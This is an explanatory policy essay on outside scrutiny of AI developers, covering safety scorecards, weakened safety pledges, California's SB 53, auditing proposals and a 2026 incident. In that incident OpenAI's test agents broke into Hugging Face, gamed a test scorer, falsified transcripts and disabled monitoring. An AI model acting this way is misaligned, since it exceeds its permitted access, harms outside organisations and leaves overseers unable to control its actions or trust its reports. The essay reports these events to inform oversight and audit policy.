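Scores have changed between editions of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. In the first edition, at the end of 2024, Anthropic ranked first of six companies with a C, no other company scored above a D+, and Meta failed, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Leading AI Companies Get Lousy Grades on Safety*. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each. It ranked Meta fourth, up from sixth in the previous edition, and xAI seventh, down from fourth.

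It is much harder to say whether the index caused any of this. In the face-analysis audits, researchers could compare the companies named in the first study with companies it had not named. The index grades nearly all of the leading developers, so there is no similar ungraded group to compare them with. New laws in California and Europe have also required companies to publish some of the documents that the graders look for. A company can also improve its grade by answering the survey or publishing a policy it already had, which is useful but doesn't change how it builds AI. xAI was under the same pressure, and its grade got worse.

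Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only disclosure, using 100 yes-or-no questions about whether a company discloses particular facts, such as where its training data came from, how much computing power it used and how many people use its model. A company that builds something dangerous can still score well if it is open about it. But outsiders can check each answer more easily than they can check an expert's opinion.

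| Edition | Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 |

The 2024 edition of the index contains the best evidence that a scorecard can get companies to disclose information. The researchers asked each developer to submit a report on itself, and the developers disclosed, on average, about 17 facts that they had never made public. They did so in direct response to the index, so there is little doubt that it caused the disclosures.

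The later fall shows that such gains may not last. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, each scored only 14. Part of the fall in the average is artificial, because the researchers replaced many questions and added new companies, some very secretive. But companies that had taken part before also dropped sharply, including Meta, which fell from 60 to 31. Companies remained especially secretive about their training data, the computing power they used, and what happened after people began using their models.

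The publishers of an index could test its influence with a randomized experiment. Stanford, for example, could score every company on all 100 questions but publish only a randomly chosen half of each company's results. If companies improved more on the published half by the next edition, publicity would be the likely reason. The drawback is that some findings would be kept from the public for a year.

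### Weaker promises under closer watch

According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers of the summer 2026 index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their models became too dangerous. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that they did so even while publicly suggesting that they were open to a pause. The same four companies had also gradually reversed their bans on military use since 2024. Journalists, watchdogs and the people behind two university-style report cards were paying close attention throughout. These outsiders saw the promises weaken and could quote the old versions, but could not make the companies keep them.

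Scrutiny may even have encouraged developers to make vaguer commitments. If a company promises a dishonesty rate below 50 percent, outsiders can show that it broke the promise by measuring a rate of 72 percent, but they have no way to test a promise to take honesty seriously. SB 53 adds to the incentive to be vague because it penalizes developers for breaking their frameworks but not for writing vague ones, as long as the frameworks cover the required topics.

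OpenAI's documents fit this account. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* and named it as the framework it uses to comply with SB 53. The new document defines its second tier of hacking ability in almost the same words as the High threshold in the Preparedness Framework. The older document also lists required safeguards beside the threshold, including the disputed ones, while the new one gives only examples of what such a model can do. In a separate section, OpenAI promises "appropriate" safeguards, suited to the model and how the company releases it. The Midas Project would have had a much harder time bringing its February complaint against that wording.

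OpenAI also had a good, innocent reason to write a separate document that matched the law. Its Preparedness Framework sets a far higher threshold for severe harm than California does: the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI (2026) also described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach, so the more precise promises remain public, but it is unclear whether California could still enforce them as part of the company's legal framework.

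Fear of fines is unlikely to be the main reason developers' promises are vague. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a precise promise carried a 5 percent chance each year of a $1 million penalty. The expected cost would be $50,000 a year, which is tiny for a company with revenue above $500 million. The company might worry more about embarrassing headlines or an investigation that let the state read its internal messages.

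Competition probably matters more than either. When Anthropic gave up its pledge in February 2026 not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance, its leaders argued that stopping alone would achieve little while rivals raced ahead. OpenAI had already written a similar exception into its framework in April 2025, saying it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The clause drew criticism at the time, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI's change came before SB 53 became law, so the law can't have started the retreat, though it may still affect how companies write their next frameworks.

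Even a promise that looks precise can fail when keeping it would hurt the company most. After the Hugging Face break-in, several safety experts argued that OpenAI's models had reached the Critical threshold, at which OpenAI had promised to stop development. Under one part of the definition, a model must be able to exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels". Nolan reported for Fortune in July that Johnston thought a plain reading favoured the critics but conceded that this phrase left room for dispute. OpenAI did not answer the question directly and said it was carrying out a review.

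People who score AI developers could discourage vague promises by giving them the same mark as missing ones. California could go further and require every framework to state which safeguard each threshold triggers, by what date, and what evidence the company will publish to show that the safeguard exists. A company could still choose a weak safeguard, but outsiders could at least tell whether it had kept its promises.

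## What did outside observers miss in the 2026 OpenAI agent incidents?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Much of OpenAI's internal conduct later became public, and it is usually clear who uncovered each fact and what access they had. The table counts days from July 11, when the agents began attacking Hugging Face.

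| Date in 2026 | Days since the attack began | What the public learned | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 16 | 5 | AI agents had broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, from its own servers |
| July 21 | 10 | The agents were OpenAI's | OpenAI, from its own records |
| August 5 | 25 | The agents had organised on a shared message board and had also broken into OpenAI's systems | OpenAI |
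| August 26 | 46 | OpenAI had missed warnings in June, and about 700 agents had joined the attack | OpenAI, and researchers it let in |
| October 4 | 85 | OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity | OpenAI |
| November 16 | 128 | OpenAI had told California that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times | The state's attorney general |

None of these facts came from someone who had only public information to work with.

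### Hugging Face noticed but could not name the attacker

Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It had detected the intruder that week, largely with its own AI tools, and knew that some internal datasets and several credentials had been reached. It described the attacker as "an autonomous AI agent system" but did not say whose. Four days later, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still attributed the attack only to an AI agent framework.

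A victim can see what an intruder does on its servers, but may not be able to tell who sent it or why. OpenAI had the records that could show both. According to YAC News' account of California's lawsuit, *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026), OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face as a concerned customer. On July 21 it announced that the agents were its own, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

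OpenAI had far more information than Hugging Face, yet noticed the attack later. On June 27, two weeks before the attack began, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert about agents using an improvised message board to move around the company's network. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that on-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI later conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was unaware of the attack while it was happening.

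OpenAI's records did not prevent the harm, just like the Washington police videos that hardly anyone watched. Hugging Face had a stronger reason to look closely because the agents were attacking its own systems.

Hugging Face was an outsider to OpenAI, but it was a single company with a security team and private access to the servers under attack, so its role was not distributed public monitoring. Ordinary users could not have found the problem by testing ChatGPT because, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the main model involved was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

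### What OpenAI let others see

OpenAI first described the message board on August 5, at the Black Hat security conference. It disclosed the June alert in a 37-page technical report on August 26. OpenAI also disclosed in the report that the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and had read 956 secrets stored inside OpenAI, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

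The report also partly explained the agents' behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that during one training run, agents increasingly learned to exploit their surroundings when the proper tools were missing or broken, and that the training sometimes rewarded them for it. Only someone with OpenAI's training records could have discovered this.

On the same day, three researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published their own findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and analysed more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, along with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the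 board, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

In July, OpenAI said that the agents behind the attack were looking for the answers to a hacking test. Wijk and colleagues found from the transcripts that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many had been set tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the required answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. Hugging Face could see from its servers what the agents had done, but not this reasoning.

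OpenAI decided how much the researchers could investigate. It planned a two-day visit, then invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. It limited them to seven questions and to events between June 26 and July 13. They did not examine earlier incidents during training, the later break-in at OpenAI, or the quality of OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes. The state says the warnings began six weeks before the attack, according to YAC News, so the earliest ones would fall outside the researchers' dates. Wijk and colleagues also did not check the claims in OpenAI's report, which they had not seen before publication.

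OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the researchers' report, except a general description of the terms. It allowed them to publish only thirty direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say so. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also admit that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators influenced some drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their findings.

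Some readers thought these terms were too restrictive. Commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* on the discussion forum LessWrong, one critic argued that the report was not independent in any sense, because OpenAI could redact it and refuse the researchers access in future. This is a strong objection to relying on such investigations for everything the public needs to know, but a weaker reason to doubt the answers the researchers gave, since they published the terms and reported plenty that was embarrassing to OpenAI. For example, they reported that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale.

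Even with their access, the researchers could not question the prototype, because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access to it. They also had far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI to analyse it. According to one of the LessWrong commenters, they mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the incident. In one case, the AI's analysis did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively.

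Members of the public contributed useful analysis once they had material to examine. One LessWrong commenter argued that the agents had invented the idea of a scorer that reads transcripts. Another pointed out that the test's public code does penalise answers obtained by an unintended route, so the agents' belief was reasonable even though OpenAI had not used that check. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* tracked OpenAI's revisions to its public account, such as the added disclosure that the incident had involved limited use of four accounts on outside services. Readers could test explanations and notice revisions, but they depended on OpenAI, or researchers it had given access, to publish the underlying facts.

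### More than 80 losses of control

State officials began to press OpenAI in August. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, announced that fifteen states had demanded information. Alabama issued a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence. The Pennsylvania announcement said OpenAI had "released" the model, although it was an internal prototype. The wording may just be loose, but even state law officers were relying on second-hand descriptions.

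California opened a formal investigation in September and served its own subpoena on September 30, according to Xinhua. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes this as part of a wider effort to monitor whether AI companies follow state law. Meanwhile, OpenAI was still finding more affected organisations. *Legal risks mount for OpenAI* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that by October 4 it had alerted more than 100 to unauthorised activity.

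The California Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI on November 16. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "recently admitted" to the office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, the complaint contrasts this with the 27 such incidents that OpenAI had disclosed publicly. On those figures, the public knew of at most about a third of the incidents.

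The gap doesn't prove that OpenAI was hiding serious incidents. The complaint is one side's case, and no court has tested it yet. The total could combine very different events, as the totals in incident databases do. Some of the undisclosed cases may have been minor, and OpenAI may still have been investigating others. Outsiders can't judge how serious these cases were without descriptions of them.

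OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the company also pointed to its technical report, the independent report, its stronger safeguards and its notices to affected organisations. The statement, as Boone and Smalley quote it, addresses neither number.

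California alleges that OpenAI obstructed its investigation, and *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) puts that accusation at the centre of the case. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen communications with outsiders. YAC News describes a reply of a 14-page letter and no documents, though this may have been the response to just one subpoena. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the state and will continue to. If the state is right, its investigation had obtained a total but not the records needed to understand it.

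The state also drew on facts that OpenAI had allowed others to publish. The complaint's figures of about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack match those of Wijk and colleagues. Another developer might conclude that inviting investigators helps plaintiffs sue it.

California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total only $400,000. It could count violations quite differently, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the fine. The state is also seeking such an order, along with any profits from the alleged violations.

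### Would the public have known without Hugging Face?

Hugging Face's announcement is good evidence that outsiders can start the accountability process. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, so the public would probably have heard about it later without the victim's warning. OpenAI admitted responsibility within ten days of the start of the attack. California then opened its formal investigation specifically into this incident, which produced the figure of more than 80.

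But the alarm depended on the agents attacking a company that could catch them. Some of the organisations OpenAI later alerted had probably noticed nothing, or had noticed an intruder without knowing where it came from. The complaint mentions attacks on informational websites and on foreign government databases containing sensitive health information. The owners of such systems may be much worse than an AI company at recognising an AI agent.

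Other incidents had no outside victim. According to the complaint, swarms of agents gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. Boone reports that in early October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was using internally had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. No outsider could have raised an alarm about either incident, because both happened inside the company.

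OpenAI sometimes discloses such events unprompted. According to KQED, on July 20, the day before OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, it reported that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub. But voluntary disclosure lets the company decide which events to mention. An outside alarm was enough to show that OpenAI's controls had failed, but not how often. A regulator that had read only Hugging Face's announcement would have known of one incident. Adding OpenAI's public disclosures would have brought the number to 27, and it took a state investigation to learn of more than 80.

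### Why SB 53 did not require a report

SB 53 requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. KQED explains that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face attack, because the requirement covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below the law's $1 billion threshold.

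The text of SB 53 lists three kinds of incident that depend on actual harm:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and this leads to death or injury
- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm

The law also requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, even if no harm results, when this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It exempts evaluations designed to elicit that behaviour, and KQED reads the exemption as covering OpenAI's test.

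That reading is debatable, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception of its own staff. Even so, it would be hard to show that the law required a report. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents tampered with transcripts to fool an automatic scorer, which may not count as deceiving the developer. The agents that could disable monitoring during internal use seem closer to the definition, but the state would still have to show that they raised the risk of a catastrophe enough. California instead sued under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws.

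SB 53's definition of a reportable incident depends mostly on harm, so a developer can be required to report one escape but not another identical one. If agents break into a hospital's computers and a patient dies, the developer has to report it, but it may not have to if a working backup prevents the death. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses because near misses are far more common than crashes and often have the same causes. SB 53 mostly lets developers decide whether to report them.

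A report under SB 53 goes to the state and need not be public, so outsiders might not have learned anything from it. OpenAI did tell law enforcement and other authorities about the attack, according to a company statement that KQED cites. California also requires companies to disclose certain data breaches. A company attacked by AI agents can therefore have a duty to tell the public when the agents' developer does not.

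### What other developers' silence means

As of July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed a failure to contain a model, according to KQED. Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developers had disclosed nothing similar. They may have had no such failures, perhaps because they ran fewer dangerous tests or isolated their models better. They may also have had failures that they kept quiet about or, like OpenAI at first, didn't notice.

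How much to read into silence depends on how likely a company with an incident would be to admit it. If *p* is the chance, before considering the silence, that a developer has had an incident, and *s* is the chance that it would keep quiet about one, then

P(incident, given silence) = *ps* ÷ (*ps* + 1 − *p*)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an observer starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that a developer has lost control of an agent. If nine in ten companies would keep quiet about a loss of control, the developer's silence lowers that chance only to 47 percent. If the law required disclosure and punished concealment, so that only one in ten would keep quiet, silence lowers it to 9 percent.

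The current situation is probably nearer the first case. No law generally requires developers to tell the public about these events, and if California's figures are right, even one of the two companies that disclosed some had left out about two-thirds. METR's report on frontier risks documented dozens more incidents of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. These incidents make it hard to assume that a company is safe because it hasn't disclosed any. Many were probably much less serious than the attack on Hugging Face, so they don't show that every developer has had a comparable failure.

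OpenAI's complaint that it is being singled out therefore has some merit, although its agents did spend two and a half days attacking someone else's servers. Unless regulators also question companies that have stayed quiet, they will mostly investigate those that disclosed something or had a victim who noticed.

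## Could public monitoring replace formal audits?

Public monitoring can't replace formal audits of what happens inside a developer. Auditors can read logs, question staff and test models before release. An audit would also reach developers that have stayed quiet about their failures, because auditors visit whether or not anyone has complained. But companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, and a large experiment in India found that auditors hired this way often reported illegal pollution as legal. Public monitoring can expose some of auditors' mistakes and point them towards problems.

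### What an auditor would examine

The most detailed proposal is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the founding paper of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched the institute in January 2026. Under the proposal, auditors would check whether a developer's safety and security claims are true, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would cover four kinds of risk: people misusing a model, the model misbehaving, theft of the model or users' data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots.

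Besides testing the model, auditors would examine how the company makes decisions and what computing hardware it has. If a company can't account for all of its computing power, it may be running a large training project that it hasn't disclosed. Auditors can also learn from interviews that staff skip a step the written policy requires.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at the whole company because an accurate test of one part can mislead. A developer may have a well-behaved public chatbot and a riskier model that only its staff use. It may loosen a filter or give the model a new tool the week after the test. Or it may protect its public service well but leave the model's weights exposed, so a thief could run the model without the safeguards the auditor approved. Thieves have already taken research from at least two frontier developers.

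Public documents rarely give the exact conditions of a test, or show whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Brundage and colleagues expect outsiders to find it even harder to assess AI systems in the future. Developers may keep their most dangerous systems for internal use, and publish less about safeguards to avoid helping criminals. More capable models may also deceive their testers or deliberately do badly on tests. Some of this information should stay confidential, so they propose that auditors read it in private and publish their conclusions.

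The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, according to how much an auditor checks and how much the auditor takes on trust.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can use | What the auditor can do | Feasible in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Test for dangerous abilities; interview key staff | Yes, after early pilots |
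| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internals; samples of training logs; computing records; past incidents | Repeat some of the company's own tests; compare decisions with policy | Expected by mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full internals of every model; detailed logs | Monitor continuously; pursue any concern | No |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Complete picture of systems, hardware and decisions | Detect active attempts to deceive the auditor | No |

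Brundage and colleagues propose starting every frontier developer at AAL-1 and soon moving the most advanced ones up to AAL-2. Audits at both levels are better at finding honest mistakes than fraud. Only AAL-4 is meant to rule out serious deception, and it was not yet possible in January, so the audits available then still depended a good deal on the developer's honesty.

Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and these organisations could gain from more demand for audits. They also know from experience what developers don't let evaluators see.

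### A pilot without a published score

In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes AVERI as a research institute that would run pilot projects to get auditing started. It does not intend to become a permanent auditor. In the summer of 2026, it tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap Google model that had been on general release for about a year.

The pilot addressed a problem for outside testers, who normally send their questions to the company's computers. The company could read the questions there and train its next model to answer them. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare this to a student seeing the exam paper in advance. Testers could avoid the problem by running the model elsewhere, but the company would then have to hand over the model's weights, its most valuable secret.

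Google and AVERI used a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose memory the operator can't read. Both sides first approved the code that would run there. Google then sent in the encrypted model, and AVERI sent in encrypted questions from an unreleased reserve set. The enclave ran the model on the questions, and only AVERI could decrypt the answers. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes an earlier trial, in 2024, that used a public model and public questions, so neither side had secrets to protect. OpenMined wrote the software for both.

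The method still required AVERI to trust Google for some things. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code, and Google's own services issued the certificate showing that the enclave was genuine. The model also fitted on a single chip, unlike the largest models.

AVERI graded the answers and gave Google a confidential report, but nobody published a safety score. The public therefore learned that the method works, but not how well the model did. AVERI tested only one model's answers and did not examine Google's security, training or decisions, so the pilot was much narrower than the audits AVERI's paper describes.

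### What Illinois will require

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, report that Illinois became the first state to require a yearly independent audit of large AI developers, and the third to regulate them, after California and New York. The governor signed the law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to hire an auditor every year if they cross the same computing power and revenue thresholds that California's SB 53 uses for its main duties. The requirement begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first crosses the thresholds, whichever is later.

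The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's rules on safety frameworks and public reports, including the requirement to follow its own framework. The report must explain any material departures, assess the company's internal controls and carry the lead auditor's signature. The auditor does not have to assess whether the framework itself is good. As under SB 53, the developer chooses most of its own safeguards, so a company that follows a weak framework can pass.

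Auditors can see everything they reasonably need, including the unredacted versions of documents the developer published with redactions. The developer can require them to read this material on its premises without copying it or taking notes. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the state.

State officials can ask for access to the report, but the act lets the developer redact that version too, so an enforcer might need other legal powers to see the evidence behind a bad finding. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. These penalties apply to developers, and the act sets none for an auditor who misses or hides a violation.

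OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, but trade groups including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress opposed the requirement because there were no certified auditors, agreed methods or accepted safety standards. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, replies that the delay until 2028 leaves time to develop all three, and that the law will encourage people to do so. That is plausible, but the field is small. The AI policy writer Anton Leicht considers METR the closest to a complete outside investigator, with Apollo Research some way behind, and thinks it unreasonable for a government to depend on one organisation.

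California is trying to increase the supply of auditors. In September 2026 it passed SB 813, which sets up a voluntary system of independent verification organisations from January 1, 2027, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, CIO Dive reports. Neither law requires developers to undergo audits.

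### When plants paid their own auditors

The best test of what happens when a company hires its own auditor comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays its auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator.

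Auditors in this system had to be recertified every two years, could work for the same plant for only three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for inaccurate reports. Despite these rules, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) say in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that they heard an audit report could cost as little as $200. For most plants, the usual price of an audit was less than the cost of taking the measurements and having a laboratory analyse them, so some auditors were evidently not taking all of the readings they reported.

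Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran a two-year experiment with the regulator, covering 473 plants. They randomly chose half of the plants for a new system with four changes:

- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had picked at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the work.
- Another agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings.
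- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Repeat measurements at a sample of the other plants, which were audited under the usual system, showed that in 29 percent of cases the auditor had reported a reading within the legal limit when the true one was above it. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

The new system reduced false reports of this kind by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. The same auditors reported more honestly under the new rules than under the old ones, so the improvement did not come from hiring better people. Plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

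Repeat measurements made it risky for auditors to cheat regularly. If each reading had an independent one-in-five chance of a second check, the agency had an 89 percent chance of checking at least one of ten falsified readings. But the researchers introduced all four changes together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the checks. They have weaker, non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy made a difference.

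The regulator also mattered. It often punished plants when it had good evidence against them, but under the usual system it considered the audits too unreliable to use and barely reviewed them. More honest reports would probably have achieved much less if the regulator had never imposed penalties.

### Would AI auditors be more honest?

Illinois forbids AI developers from making an auditor's payment depend on the audit's result. This removes the most direct pressure on auditors, but those in Gujarat had a reason to be lenient even without such a deal, because a plant that disliked an honest report could hire a different auditor. AI developers will also be able to switch auditors for this reason.

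| | Gujarat's usual system | Gujarat's experiment | Illinois from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | Plant | Researchers, at random | Developer |
| Who pays? | Plant | Central fund | Developer |
| Does anyone repeat the checks? | Very little oversight | Yes, a random 20 percent | Not required |
| Does accuracy affect pay? | No | Yes, in the second year | Not required |
| Is there a limit on keeping one auditor? | Three years in a row | Plants had no choice of auditor | No |

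Losing a client could hurt an AI auditor more than it would hurt a plant auditor in Gujarat. A team there could audit up to 15 plants a year. If it audited 15 and charged each the same fee, offending one client would put about 7 percent of its income at risk. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so an AI auditor might have just four as clients. Offending one, again with equal fees, would put a quarter of its income at risk.

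AI auditors may be harder to corrupt in other ways. Journalists and rival experts will read their reports, whereas Gujarat's auditors reported to the plant and the regulator. Some evaluators also protect their independence. AVERI took no payment for the Gemini pilot and refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives, though it accepts free use of several companies' models. The 29 percent figure is therefore not a forecast for Illinois. But an auditor judging whether a company's internal controls are adequate can soften the verdict without writing anything plainly false, and a second person can't check that verdict by measuring again, as they could with a pollution reading.

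Companies can pay for audits without choosing the auditors. MINT Research quotes Brundage suggesting a rule that "auditees can pay but not select", or a fund that the whole industry pays into. A founding member of Meta's Oversight Board, writing for Just Security, also favours an industry-wide fund, having seen Meta choose many of the board's first members and remain its only funder.

Brundage and colleagues also want a body to oversee auditors, modelled on the one that has overseen American financial auditors since 2002. Changing who picks the auditor may be politically harder. Duflo and colleagues note that when Congress created the American body, it did not require companies to change auditors regularly, though three former heads of the securities regulator had argued for this.

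### The case for relying on outsiders

One argument for public monitoring over formal audits is that a developer can't choose the monitors, pay them or edit their findings. xAI could not stop anyone from photographing its turbines, whereas OpenAI limited what Wijk and colleagues could investigate and publish when it let them study the Hugging Face attack.

Outsiders also watch all year and cover far more organisations. Illinois's audits will begin in 2028, happen once a year and apply to a few very large developers. They will not cover a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool or a city that runs a chatbot. For products like these, public reports have already led to improvements, such as more accurate face analysis and a safer database design at Replit.

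This argument is strong for products in use but weak for developers, because the public cannot observe their training runs. Companies also have some influence over product testing, since testers usually need an account. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for researchers who test in good faith, which suggests that some currently feel at risk.

### The case that only audits will do

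The public cannot see several of the most serious dangers until it is too late. A foreign government could steal a model's weights without affecting any users. Agents inside the company could disable their own monitoring. The public knew of only 27 losses of control when California's investigators learned of more than 80, even though OpenAI had made disclosures and a victim had raised the alarm.

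Visible signs of misbehaviour may also disappear before a model's release. In a proposal that MINT Research describes, Apollo Research argues that a model may begin scheming partway through training, then learn to hide it or lose the visible signs when the developer corrects them. Apollo tested partly trained versions of an OpenAI model in a scenario that tempted the model to break a promise. An earlier version sided with the grader over the developer's wishes 40 percent of the time, and a later one did so 87 percent of the time. Users only have access to the finished model, so they could not have seen this change.

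Brundage and colleagues cite cases in which British and American government institutes used special access to test models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed.

All this shows that somebody needs inside access, but not that an auditor will use it well. OpenAI had more access to its own agents than any auditor will, and its staff still let the test continue after the June alert. Wijk and colleagues did not study how the agents had learned their behavior, because the agreed terms left it out. An audit that ended that May might have warned that staff handled alerts badly, but it could not have caught an attack that began in July. Catching the attack would have required the continuous monitoring of AAL-3, which Brundage and colleagues considered unachievable at the start of the year.

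Leicht proposes putting evaluators inside the companies permanently. They would read internal messages, look through logs and question executives. The US government would insist on their access and be available to act on their warnings. Leicht concedes that people who spend all day with a company's staff may become reluctant to criticise them. Government backing would let evaluators be tougher than they can be now, when companies choose whether to invite them, but officials would still have to oversee the evaluators.

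### Could public monitoring get in the way?

Public monitoring might also make audits worse. A screenshot of a chatbot saying something ridiculous can spread in an hour, but outsiders are unlikely to notice that a company has left its model weights unsecured. If managers and lawmakers worry most about the scandals they have seen, auditors may spend their limited time on those. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors can easily drift towards what is easiest to examine and away from the biggest risks. The face-analysis companies seem to have done something similar when they improved on the task that outsiders had tested.

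A lack of public complaints could also mislead legislators into deciding that compulsory audits are unnecessary. Even if thousands of people test a chatbot every day and make few serious complaints, they are not testing the company's security or its unreleased models, so the lack of complaints is no evidence about either.

These fears are reasonable, but little direct evidence supports them. The reanalysis of Olken's Indonesian trial found hints of the opposite problem, that audits discourage public monitoring. After the Hugging Face attack, publicity led state officials to demand more internal information.

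Audits can also give false comfort, and people may trust a signed report more than an absence of complaints. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 percent of developers are breaking their frameworks. A careful auditor catches 80 percent of those and a lenient one 20 percent, and neither fails a developer that is complying. A pass from the careful auditor lowers the chance that a developer is breaking its framework to about 8 percent, while a pass from the lenient one lowers it only to about 26 percent. The two reports could look identical, so readers need to know who chose the auditor and whether anyone repeated the checks.

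### Which method can answer which question

Whether public monitoring can replace an audit depends on what someone wants to know.

| Question | What the public can find out | What an auditor with access can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Does a product harm its users? | Real examples, often quickly, but not how common they are | How common they are, from usage records and complaints |
| Did the developer publish what it promised, on time? | Yes, from release dates and saved web pages | The same, with little added |
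| Does it follow its promises internally? | Only what the developer or a member of staff reveals | Often, from records and interviews |
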